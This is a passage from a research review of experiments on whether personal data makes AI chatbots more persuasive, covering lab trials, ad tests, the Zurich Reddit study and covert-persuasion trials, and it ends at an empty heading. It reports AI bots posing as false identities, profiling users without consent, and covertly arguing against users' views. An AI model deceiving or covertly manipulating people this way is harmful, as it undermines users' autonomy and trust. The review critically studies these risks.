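Finally, the outcome measured was opinion, and changes of opinion do not reliably predict what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Models prompted to use information changed attitudes more than models given other prompts, but they did not change behaviour more. In a second study, information about the issue was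 among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. The ranking that puts information far above personal data may therefore not hold for donations, votes or purchases.

### Tailored explanations of a flood budget

Yazan and colleagues measured both an attitude and a decision in their May 2026 experiment with a fictional flood-defence budget. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued to 407 people in the UK that experts had exaggerated the project's risks.

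For half of the participants, the assistant explained its arguments through the person's work, studies or hobbies. Independently of this, the assistant was either neutral or warm. The warm version praised the person's questions and added emojis. The table shows how many points people's confidence in the experts fell. The differences are adjusted for background variables, so they do not exactly match the differences between the averages.

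| | Plain explanation | Tailored explanation | Difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 | 4.4 | −7.6 (−14.2 to −1.0) |
| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 | +4.1 (−2.5 to +10.7) |
| Average of both tones | | | −1.7 (−6.4 to +2.9) |

The neutral, untailored assistant had the largest estimated persuasive effect. Tailoring made the neutral assistant less persuasive and may have made the warm one more persuasive. The difference between these two effects, called an interaction, was 11.7 points (95% CI 2.3 to 21.1). The estimated effect of the warm, tailored assistant was 3.6 points smaller than that of the neutral, untailored one, with an interval from −10.2 to +3.0.

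Yazan and colleagues suggest several reasons, none of which the experiment tested. The plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a question about flood risk. Analogies with someone's hobby may have weakened the arguments, since they had nothing to do with the budget. Personal references may have seemed natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one.

With only about 100 people per version, the study could not estimate the effects of tailoring precisely. It had 80% power to detect an effect of tailoring within one tone only if that effect was at least about 9.5 points, which is more than the average effect of the whole conversation. The interaction between tailoring and tone is even harder to estimate because it is a difference between two uncertain differences, and its standard error is twice that of the average effect of tailoring. The finding that tailoring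 reduces the persuasiveness of a neutral assistant but not of a warm one is therefore a reasonable hypothesis to test in a larger study, but it is too uncertain to guide the design of a chatbot.

The average over both tones is more reliable, and it makes a gain of more than about 3 points unlikely for this kind of tailoring. But it is too imprecise to show whether there is a gain as small as the British one. People's changes in confidence had a standard deviation of 24 points, so reliably detecting a gain of 0.43 points without further adjustment would take nearly 50,000 people per version.

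For decisions, I combined the counts for the two tones. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 55% rejected it after talking to a tailored assistant and 59% after talking to a plain one. The difference is −3.5 percentage points, with an interval from about −15 to +8. Tailoring could therefore have a moderate benefit or a moderate harm, but not a large benefit.

### Investment advice that used people's circumstances

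*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), a trial from September 2026, found such a large benefit. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and the team had chosen them so that any order was defensible. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for one of the six possible orders. The software had assigned that order in advance, regardless of the participant's own ranking.

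All the chatbots received the participant's initial ranking and the reasons for it. Half also received the person's demographic details and values, with instructions to link every reply to at least one fact about the person's life. For example, they used income and household to describe what was at stake, and age to discuss how long the person might invest. Separately, half the chatbots matched their communication style to the person's personality.

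Matching the style had no reliable effect, but using the personal facts made people more likely to change their ranking. Among people whose chatbot used these facts, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, a difference of 24 percentage points (interval roughly 12 to 36). Some of them may have moved away from the chatbot's ranking, but the odds of moving further towards it also about doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% CI 1.23 to 3.38). People did not rate the personalized chatbot as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent, though they reported that it had influenced them more.

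This is the best evidence so far that giving a chatbot someone's profile can change what that person decides in a conversation. Even the generic chatbot knew what the person had chosen and why. The software rotated the chatbot's ranking through all six orders, so the personal facts could not consistently have favoured that ranking. GPT-5.4 apparently used the same kinds of facts to support whichever order it had to defend.

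The comparison still has two weaknesses. The generic chatbot received neither the participant's profile nor the instruction to connect the stocks to the person's life, and no group received somebody else's profile. Talk of retirement plans or household bills might have made the choice feel more important even if the details were wrong. The generic chatbot was also much weaker than it could have been. It spoke in a flat tone and could use only figures and arguments from the company profiles, which participants could already read. This rule kept it from telling people many things they did not know, which was the main advantage of the most persuasive British chatbots.

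The flood budget and stock results differ by more than chance would easily explain, even though both experiments used GPT-5.4 and openly mentioned people's backgrounds. The most likely reason is that someone's age and income can justify preferring a safer or riskier stock, whereas a hobby is no reason to approve or reject a flood budget. Rahman and colleagues make a similar point about earlier research, in which personal attributes often served only to target a message. The stocks were also meant to be close in quality, so a little persuasion could change how people ranked them. In addition, the stock chatbot recommended a specific ranking, while the flood assistant never told people what to decide.

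Personalization may also help more when the model is limited in what it can say. The estimated gains from personal data were largest in the debates with GPT-4 and the investment trial. Both severely restricted the generic version, the debates in length and the trial in evidence. The gain was tiny for the British chatbots, which had room to make many claims. But short texts cannot be the whole explanation, because tailoring GPT-4's 200-word political messages to the reader's traits produced no detectable gain. Those messages covered topics such as NATO and sanctions on China, where a reader's age or occupation rarely changes the strength of the case.

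## Evidence from transcripts, advertising and everyday use

In most conversation experiments, researchers decided in advance which chatbots would receive personal data. They can also read the transcripts afterwards to check whether people changed their views more when the chatbot tailored its replies. Other teams have studied advertisements on Facebook, arguments on Reddit, or chatbots that people used for days or weeks. These studies are closer to ordinary life, but it is harder to tell what caused their results.

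### Tactics in the transcripts

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models than the British project had. In their second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 discussed either a $15 minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The chatbot always argued against the person's view, using either a plain instruction to persuade or the British project's information prompt.

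To find out which tactics worked, the team gave batches of conversations to GPT-5 mini and asked it why some models and prompts had persuaded people more than others. They merged its answers into ten tactics. GPT-5.2 then rated how strongly the chatbot used each tactic in 4,790 conversations, from 1 (absent) to 5 (pervasive). A research assistant also rated 100 of these conversations, and those ratings correlated with GPT-5.2's for every tactic.

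Two of the tactics involve a kind of personalization that doesn't require a profile in advance. In one, the chatbot asks personal questions about someone's situation or priorities, such as which state they live in. In the other, it tailors its replies to what the person has just said. If someone mentions living in Idaho, for example, it might discuss wages in Idaho's counties.

For each tactic separately, Chen and colleagues fitted a regression of this form:

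$$\Delta_i = \alpha + \beta r_i + \text{background variables} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how far person $i$ moved towards the chatbot's position on a five-point scale, $r_i$ is the rating of the tactic in their conversation, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the movement the model doesn't explain. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra movement associated with a rating one step higher.

| Tactic | Coefficient (95% CI) |
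|---|---|
| Suggesting action outside the chat | 0.379 (0.337 to 0.421) |
| Rapport and affirmation | 0.121 (0.082 to 0.159) |
| Presenting the chat as joint problem-solving | 0.113 (0.078 to 0.148) |
| Personal questions | 0.085 (0.056 to 0.114) |
| Tailored replies | 0.082 (0.041 to 0.124) |
| Appeals to morals and values | 0.043 (0.013 to 0.073) |
| Alternatives and compromises | 0.026 (0.006 to 0.047) |
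| Named sources and numbers | 0.007 (−0.013 to 0.026) |
| Hedging and trade-offs | −0.117 (−0.152 to −0.082) |
| Rebutting and challenging the person | −0.334 (−0.365 to −0.303) |

One point on a five-point scale equals 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, so moving from no tailoring to pervasive tailoring would be associated with about 8 more points of persuasion. That is about 19 times the gain the British project found from using personal data. If the association were causal, tailoring within a conversation would be a very powerful tactic.

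### Why the coefficients are not effects

Chen and colleagues warn against a causal reading, because chatbots may change tactics depending on how receptive someone is. An open-minded person is more likely to answer questions and explain their circumstances, which gives the chatbot more to tailor its replies to than answers like "no" and "I disagree" do. Open-minded people may also be more likely to change their minds, whatever the chatbot does.

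Suppose that talkative people move 0.62 points on average and guarded people 0.54, whatever tactics the chatbot uses. Suppose also that the chatbot's tailoring is rated 4 with talkative people and 3 with guarded people. The regression would then estimate an effect of 0.08 points per rating step, almost exactly the coefficient in the table, even though tailoring had no effect.

The behaviors with the largest coefficients look even more like consequences of persuasion. A chatbot would usually suggest phoning a state representative once the person seems to agree with it, and would keep rebutting someone who keeps objecting. Chen and colleagues suggest that calls to action may help explain why GPT-5 did so well with the plain prompt. That is possible, but GPT-5 could easily have made those calls because people already seemed persuaded.

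The team also compared only conversations with the same model and prompt, and the coefficients hardly changed. This rules out that tailoring looks effective merely because more persuasive models do more of it. It doesn't rule out receptiveness as an explanation, because much of the remaining variation between conversations comes from the person.

The team assigned the prompts at random, so they provide a rough check. The table shows the average rating for the two personal tactics and the average persuasive effect of each combination, in points on the five-point scale.

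| Model | Prompt | Personal questions | Tailored replies | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Plain | 4.04 | 4.15 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | Information | 2.81 | 4.12 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain | 3.83 | 3.89 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Information | 3.53 | 3.87 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4 | Plain | 3.62 | 3.92 | 0.33 |
| Grok 4 | Information | 3.36 | 3.87 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 | Plain | 1.93 | 3.58 | 0.48 |
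| Gemini 3 | Information | 2.31 | 3.69 | 0.54 |

The prompt that led to more personal questions also led to more persuasion for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but to less for Claude and Grok. Tailoring barely varied with the prompt, so it can't explain these differences in persuasion. These results give little support to the positive coefficient, but they don't prove that personal questions are useless, because the prompts changed many other things and the effects have wide margins of error.

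The table also shows that the British finding that information persuades does not hold for every model. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt and found no overall advantage, because the prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so.

To compare strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the model one at random before each conversation, so a person's receptiveness could not affect which one it was given. Receptiveness could still affect how the model carried out the strategy, including how many claims it made, so the association between the number of claims and persuasion may partly reflect how receptive people already were.

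### The tactic that came first in the ranking

The election experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues show that a ranking of tactics can mislead. In the American experiment, the chatbot received voters' written reasons for their preferences. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it then argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris for about six minutes. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, while Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards him. The effects were larger in experiments in Canada and Poland.

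The team examined 27 strategies in the transcripts, some from earlier research and some suggested by o1, an OpenAI model. This analysis ranked personalization first, but the fourth experiment described by Yazan and colleagues later found no significant benefit from it. The first three experiments had no unpersonalized chatbots, so the analysis could only compare conversations in which personalization was more or less prominent, and the participants helped determine how prominent it was.

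Chen and colleagues object to experiments that remove a tactic because forbidding a chatbot to use facts may damage its performance in other ways, which would exaggerate the value of facts. If forbidding personalization did the same, personalization would look more useful than it is, so this side effect cannot easily explain why the fourth experiment found no clear benefit. That result is still compatible with a small gain, such as the 0.43 points in the British project, but it undermines the idea that personalization was the most important thing the chatbots did.

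### Personalized advertisements on Meta

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) ran personalized advertisements on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements promoted articles in *The Guardian*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1 wrote them for four audiences: women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over.

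At first the models personalized very inconsistently, and better prompts did not help much. The team therefore sorted what the models were doing into three strategies and asked for each one separately:

- Linguistic personalization changes the tone or style, for instance by using informal, energetic language for young adults.
- Conceptual personalization adds a theme that is not in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers.
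- Contextual personalization picks out details already in the article. An advertisement for a hiking article might stress endurance to men and scenery to women.

This produced 720 personalized advertisements and 60 generic ones written for a broad audience. GPT-4o scored each for persuasiveness, relevance and faithfulness to the article, and the team chose the best ones for a single travel article. Selecting the generic version the same way made it a stronger baseline than one unedited draft would have been.

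Each audience in the UK saw five versions, one with a picture but no text. The outcome was engagement, meaning any like, share, comment or save. The table gives the percentage of people reached who engaged.

| Audience | Picture only | Generic text | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
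| Aged 55 or over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

None of the three strategies significantly raised engagement overall. Linguistic personalization did significantly worse among older adults than its overall effect would predict (*P* = 0.005), and somewhat better among women (*P* = 0.06).

Across all the audiences and strategies in the table, about 22.0% of people engaged with a personalized advertisement and 20.6% with the generic one. The difference is 1.4 percentage points, with an approximate interval from −0.5 to +3.2. The top of that range would be a 15% relative increase in engagement, so the test was too small to rule out a commercially useful gain.

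The picture without any text also got 20.6%. If adding text made no overall difference to engagement, engagement with this advertisement was a poor measure of whether one text was better than another. Among women, all three personalized texts beat the generic text, but none clearly beat the picture alone, so the generic text may simply have put some women off. Liking a travel advertisement is also very different from changing one's mind.

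### How the platform affects the comparison

Meta's testing tool divides an audience into separate groups and assigns each group one version of an advertisement. Meta's software then selects who within each group sees the advertisement, based partly on its text, so different versions can reach different kinds of people. The comparison is therefore not fully randomized, a flaw it shares with the earlier Facebook experiments on personality.

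Imagine that 30% of frequent clickers and 10% of other people engage with an advertisement, whatever it says. If the software shows the generic version to equal numbers of both groups, 20% of viewers engage. If something in the personalized text leads the software to show that version to an audience that is 70% frequent clickers, 24% engage. The personalized version seems 4 points better, although nobody responded to the personalization. The opposite pattern of delivery would hide a real benefit. El Fraihi and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, but that doesn't remove differences in clicking habits or interests.

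They also showed that text alone can change who sees an advertisement. In a separate experiment, they set no target audience and let Meta choose among all adults in the UK. Men made up 62.7% of the people reached by the picture without text, but 54.4% when it had text in a style meant for women. Picking out details to suit young adults raised the share of people aged 18 to 24 from 41% to 49%.

Text with a style or theme meant for older adults lowered their share of the audience, from 14% for the picture alone to 8%. The software apparently didn't associate the article with older people even without that text.

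Personalized versions also generally cost less per interaction. Among young adults, the linguistic version cost €0.10 per interaction and the generic one €0.13. A campaign might therefore benefit from personalization even if it makes the message no more persuasive to any individual reader, because the platform delivers the message at a lower cost. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that this influence over who sees what may be the greater risk.

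The team also showed the same texts to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic version as the most appealing, although it had no advantage on Meta. Older adults thought their peers would prefer the linguistic version, which did badly with older adults there. Judgements of appeal were again an unreliable guide to behaviour, though the uneven delivery on Meta makes it hard to say how much of the disagreement between the survey and the Meta results came from the readers.

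### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to measuring persuasion in an ordinary setting with an experiment on Reddit, but they ran it without the participants' consent. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly posted replies written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

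*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short summary of the results, describes three randomly assigned versions. The generic version used only the text of the post. For the personalized version, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third used a model fine-tuned on replies that had earned deltas. In every version, the system drafted 16 replies and a model picked the winner in a knockout tournament.

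| Version | Share of replies that earned a delta (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% (13% to 25%) |
| Generic | 16.8% (12% to 23%) |
| Fine-tuned on successful replies | 9.0% (5% to 14%) |
| Human users | 2.7% (2% to 3%) |

The Decoder reported these results under the heading "Personalized AI showed the highest persuasive power". The personalized version did have the highest average, but it led the generic one by only 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were equal in size, the interval for that difference runs from about −7 to +9.5 points, so personalization could have cut the success rate by two fifths or raised it by more than half.

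This was a good test in some ways. Both versions went through the same drafting and selection, so the generic one was strong, and the people who judged the replies were arguing about opinions they had chosen to post. But posters had set out their views at length, often with reasons, so even the generic version had much of the information a persuader would want. The inferred traits may also have been wrong for some people.

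The biggest weakness is missing data. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478. The replies may have influenced some deletions, since a poster might have regretted being persuaded or found a comment unsettlingly personal. Based on the success rates, the analysis included about 70 deltas, while The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, so roughly half of the deltas seem to have come from comments that the analysis left out.

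The comparison with human users has further problems, because the researchers did not choose at random which posts people would answer and the bots could lie about who they were. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them, and found claims to a personal or professional identity in 43%. A false claim of personal experience can be very persuasive on a forum where people normally tell the truth about themselves, and it requires no knowledge of the reader.

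Jaidka and Ahmed also found references to the reader's identity or to social groups in 46% of the comments. The released comments are not labeled by version, so outsiders cannot check whether such references were more common in the personalized version or compare how many deltas they earned in each version.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. In a statement quoted by Retraction Watch, the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and said they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the project had produced important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer called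 the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers' paper is no longer public.

The personalized version raises the more serious consent problem. People who post on r/ChangeMyView invite arguments against their opinions, but they haven't agreed to let a stranger search their past comments for clues to their ethnicity and use what they find to influence them. Asking permission would remove the surprise, and perhaps some of the realism, but researchers could keep the deleted posts and ask people later whether their views had really changed.

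Without the full data or a published paper, I would conclude only that the result gives no sign that inferred demographics made a large difference in a realistic debate. It is far too imprecise to show that they made no difference. I would not use the 18% figure to estimate how persuasive personalized AI is in general.

### Five days of advice

The five-day Google DeepMind trial tested personalization that built up over repeated conversations. Participants had agreed to seek relationship advice from the chatbot, which had no fixed opinion to promote. The trial therefore measured how willing people were to take a personalized chatbot's suggestions, not how much it could change their views.

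People whose chatbot had memory or a survey profile rated it as much more personalized than the control group did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations respectively. But after the first session, both groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the profile. Besides the possible effect of the instructions, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon.

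Willingness to take advice rose over the week in all three groups, and it rose faster with the survey profile than in the control group (*P* = 0.046). Neither kind of personalization overtook the ordinary chatbot, but the estimates imply that by the fifth session the ordinary chatbot's lead had halved to about 0.21 standard deviations over the profile and had narrowed only slightly, to 0.27, over memory.

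The memory group's chatbot started with the personalization instructions but no memories, which allows a cleaner test of what the memories added. If people's reaction to the instructions stayed the same all week, any later change in the gap would come from the memories. The gap narrowed by 0.02 scale points per session, with an interval from about −0.03 to +0.07. Over the remaining four sessions, that adds up to 0.08 points, or about 0.28 at the top of the interval. Both totals are smaller than the 0.34 points by which the memory group started behind.

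After the last session, the team tested whether people would rely on the chatbot too much. Participants had to think of alternative uses for a household item, and believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Some of the chatbot's suggestions were impossible. The memory group accepted 0.12 more of these than the control group, and the profile group accepted 0.17 more. Neither difference was significant, and both intervals run from roughly −0.25 to +0.55. The memory group also accepted 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions (*P* = 0.027), but accepting good suggestions is not over-reliance, and this result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests.

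Memory may have a greater effect on how much people reveal. The number of personal disclosures in users' messages grew by 0.25 per session in the memory group and 0.16 in the control group (*P* = 0.011), although both groups described their conversations as equally intimate. This result is also exploratory. If it holds up, a chatbot with memory would gradually collect more of the information that personalization depends on, without its users noticing that they were sharing more.

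Feelings of closeness to the chatbot and ratings of its competence and usefulness rose at about the same rate in every group over the five days. Researchers who followed only users of a personalized chatbot would have found the same increase and might have attributed it to personalization. The team designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

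### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a much longer period and a chatbot that did try to change opinions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom chatbot for eight weeks, which covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

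Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. If the groups were equal in size, the standard error for the covert effect would be about 0.044 before adjusting for people's earlier opinions, so the true effect may well be zero.

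This experiment did not vary personalization, so it does not directly test whether a profile would have helped. It does show how much the setting can change how persuasive AI is. Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to spend several minutes on the topic, whereas people in everyday use ask about recipes, spreadsheets and homework, and an economic policy may seldom come up. Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

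In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Campaigns and intelligence agencies can use models that out-persuade experts in studies, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of such persuasion in the real world. This is a reason to doubt that study results carry over unchanged, but a weak one by itself, because a hidden campaign that moved opinion by one point would be hard to notice.

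The same caution applies to the personalization gain. In the British project, personal data made conversations about 5% more persuasive. If the proportion were the same in everyday use, personal data would add about 0.05 points to a one-point shift, which is far too small to matter in most circumstances. But personal data could also help in ways that a survey experiment cannot measure, because the researchers choose the topic and the participant has already agreed to talk. The covert chatbot waited for its topic to come up. A chatbot with detailed personal data might find a way to raise the subject, or recognize when the user was worried about money and ready to discuss it.

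## Analysis choices and subgroup searches

Most good estimates of the personalization gain are within a point or two of zero. Ordinary analysis choices can move an estimate by that much, so even a careful and honest team can find a gain that doesn't exist. The risk grows when a team finds no average gain and starts looking for subgroups on whom personalization worked.

### Forking paths

A *P* value assumes that the researchers would have run the same test whatever the data had looked like. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that this is often false even when a team runs only one test. Write $y$ for the data, $\phi$ for all the choices in an analysis, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare, and $T$ for the resulting test. A team that fixes its choices in advance computes $T(y;\phi)$. A team that goes fishing computes $T(y;\phi_1)$, $T(y;\phi_2)$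 and so on, and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think a third case is much more common:

$$T(y;\phi(y))$$

Here the team computes a single test, but its choices depend on the data it has seen.

Suppose a team expects tailored messages to persuade better, but finds no difference overall and a clear one among strong partisans. That makes sense, because a model can easily guess what partisans care about. A difference among independents would also have made sense, because their opinions are less fixed. In both cases the team tests one sensible hypothesis and doesn't feel that it searched for it. But there were two ways to get a publishable result by chance, and a real study has many more.

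Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticize researchers for tests they never ran, because a *P* value is itself a claim about data that never occurred. It describes how often chance would produce such a result in repeated studies. They have some sympathy with the reply that researchers should report what they found, and that different data would rightly have led to a different paper, but the *P* value then no longer has its stated meaning. They add that the problem is minor when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. Some personalization experiments have very large samples, but hardly any have found large effects.

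Choices made before the main analysis also matter. The psychologist Rubin imagines a researcher who finds that questionnaire scores are skewed and takes their logarithm so that they suit a standard test. Each step is good practice, but basing the decision to transform the scores on the data raises the chance of a false positive. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, sees little difference between such choices and the choice of a test.

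### Counting the forks

The table lists choices a team might face in an experiment on personalized messages about four political issues. Each option has some justification.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Attitude; rated persuasiveness; willingness to act | 3 |
| Scale | Average of several questions; the single clearest question | 2 |
| Exclusions | Nobody; people who failed an attention check; those people and very fast readers | 3 |
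| Issues | All four pooled; any one of them alone | 5 |
| Reference group | Generic message; wrongly targeted message | 2 |
| Background variables | None; party and ideology | 2 |
| What counts as personalized | Messages using any number of traits; only those using five or more | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 720 possible analyses. If all versions of the message were equally effective, an average of 36 would be significant at the 5% level, 18 of them in favour of personalization. The analyses share most of their data, so significant results tend to occur together in the same experiment. Many experiments would produce none, but one could produce a hundred by chance.

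Hackenburg and Margetts faced several of these choices in their experiment with GPT-4. They added background variables to their planned models and dropped people who failed attention checks. They had planned to treat the generic message as one tailored to zero traits when estimating the value of each extra trait. They later left it out because its prompt was slightly different, and reported that the result held either way.

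The choice of reference group could have reversed the finding on NATO. Researchers studying that issue alone could have concluded that targeting works if they compared it with wrong targeting, or that it backfires if they compared it with the generic message. Researchers should therefore choose their comparison before seeing the results.

Flexible analysis can also hide a real gain from personalization. A team that hopes to find no effect can choose a noisy outcome measure and not adjust for people's earlier opinions, and its null result will look no more suspicious than any other team's.

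### Choices special to language models

Researchers who experiment with language models must also choose how to produce the messages. They write the personalized and generic prompts, pick a model and version, and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Hackenburg and Margetts used one prompting approach and the default temperature of 1.0. They could not be certain that the model stayed the same throughout, because some researchers reported that GPT-4's performance changed while the experiment was running, though OpenAI denied changing the model.

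The choice of model can matter more than personalization. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, switching between two versions of GPT-4o changed the persuasive effect by eight times the estimated gain from using personal data. A team that tries several models and prompts in small pilot studies, then reports the combination with the largest gap between personalized and generic messages, has in effect run many experiments.

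Readers can reanalyze a published dataset with other exclusions or background variables, but they can't use it to find out how participants would have responded to a different prompt. The British team partly addressed this problem by assigning eight persuasion prompts at random, so its estimate of the gain doesn't depend on a single wording.

Using a model to rate the transcripts adds further choices, such as which model and prompt to use. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much these choices affect conclusions by repeating 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as classifying the ideology of a text, with 18 models and several prompts. They used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models they tested led to a wrong conclusion for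 about 31% of hypotheses, and missed differences were more common than false ones.

Researchers could easily manipulate results on purpose, because at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Errors were most common when the true *P* value was close to 0.05. More capable models made fewer errors, so the models of late 2026 probably do better. However, high accuracy on the labels did not guarantee a correct conclusion.

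This problem doesn't affect the main estimates of the personalization gain, because participants reported their own opinions. It matters more for claims about how personalization works, such as the association Chen and colleagues found between tailored replies and persuasion using GPT-5.2's ratings. Checking a sample by hand helps. Hackenburg and colleagues had professional fact-checkers examine 198 messages, and GPT-4o's counts of factual claims correlated with theirs at 0.87. That is good agreement, but Baumann and colleagues' results suggest also checking whether the conclusion holds with human labels alone.

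### Searching for subgroups

If there is no true difference in any of $k$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

For four issues tested separately it is about 19%. For six subgroup comparisons it is about 26%.

Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether the effect of targeted messages differed by six traits. They found no significant difference by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion, but they did find one by age, with people aged 46 or over more persuaded than younger people. One significant result among six could easily occur by chance. If the effect were the same for every group, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time. That figure is approximate because traits such as age and religion are related, and because a trait with several categories allows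 more than one comparison. The age difference was also not among the team's three preregistered questions.

The result may not even concern personalization. Older people could have been more persuaded by everything GPT-4 wrote. Suppose that targeted messages moved older people by 6 points and younger people by 4, while generic messages moved them by 7.4 and 5.4. Older people would then respond more to targeted messages, but the personalization gain would be −1.4 points in both groups. A finding that personalization works better on older people requires a difference between two gains:

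$$(\bar{Y}_{\text{targeted}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{generic}})_{46+} - (\bar{Y}_{\text{targeted}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{generic}})_{\text{under }46}$$

The team has published its data, so anyone can calculate this. The British experiments also recorded people's ages, so their data could be used to test whether personal data helped more with people over 46. A negative result would not settle the matter, because those experiments used different information and took place in a different country. A positive result would be good evidence, since nobody chose the age boundary by looking at those data. Proper confirmation would take a new experiment with the boundary, the outcome and the formula above fixed beforehand.

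Researchers often conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other, without subtracting one effect from the other. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests that this mistake is one of the main reasons why so many small studies seem to find such differences. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, for example, accurate targeting beat wrong targeting by 4.66 points on NATO (*P* < 0.001) and by 3.08 points on China (*P* = 0.082). The two effects differ by 1.58 points, with a standard error of about 2, so the experiment gives no real evidence that accuracy mattered more for one issue than for the other, even though only the NATO effect is significant.

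### Why subgroup differences need huge samples

Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, shows why interactions, such as a difference between two age groups' gains, are so hard to measure. Let $N$ people read either a personalized or a generic message, in equal numbers, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of their answers. The standard error of the gain is

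$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Now divide the same people into two equal age groups and subtract one group's gain from the other's. This uses four averages, each from a quarter of the sample:

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. Gelman assumes that an interaction will typically be half the size of the average effect, as when the gain is 2.5 points in one group and 1.5 in the other. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error is then a quarter as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, restoring the original ratio takes $4^2 = 16$ times as many people.

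Without the extra people, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and studies that do detect it will greatly exaggerate its size. Gelman therefore warns against designing a study around an average effect, failing to find one, and then looking for interactions instead.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction, as Gelman explains in his 2023 follow-up of the same title. If the gain is 3 points in one group and 1 in the other, the interaction is as large as the average gain, and 4 times the sample is enough. If the gain is 4 points in one group and zero in the other, the original sample size is enough. Personalization could plausibly help persuade some people and put others off, which could make the interaction larger than the average gain. But a team needs some reason to expect this other than having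 failed to find an average gain.

Even the British experiments, with nearly 77,000 participants, would probably miss an interaction of typical size. Their estimate of 0.43 points was about four standard errors from zero. If the participants were split into two equal groups whose gains differed by half that amount, the difference would be about one standard error from zero, and the chance of detecting it would be about 17%.

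For the age result, the *P* values that Hackenburg and Margetts report imply that answers had a standard deviation of about 20 points. A new experiment that split its participants equally by age and by version of the message would therefore need about 50,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between the age groups' gains. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 5,600, which is affordable. A sensible first experiment could test for a large difference and leave open whether there is a small one.

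### A targeting rule that learns noise

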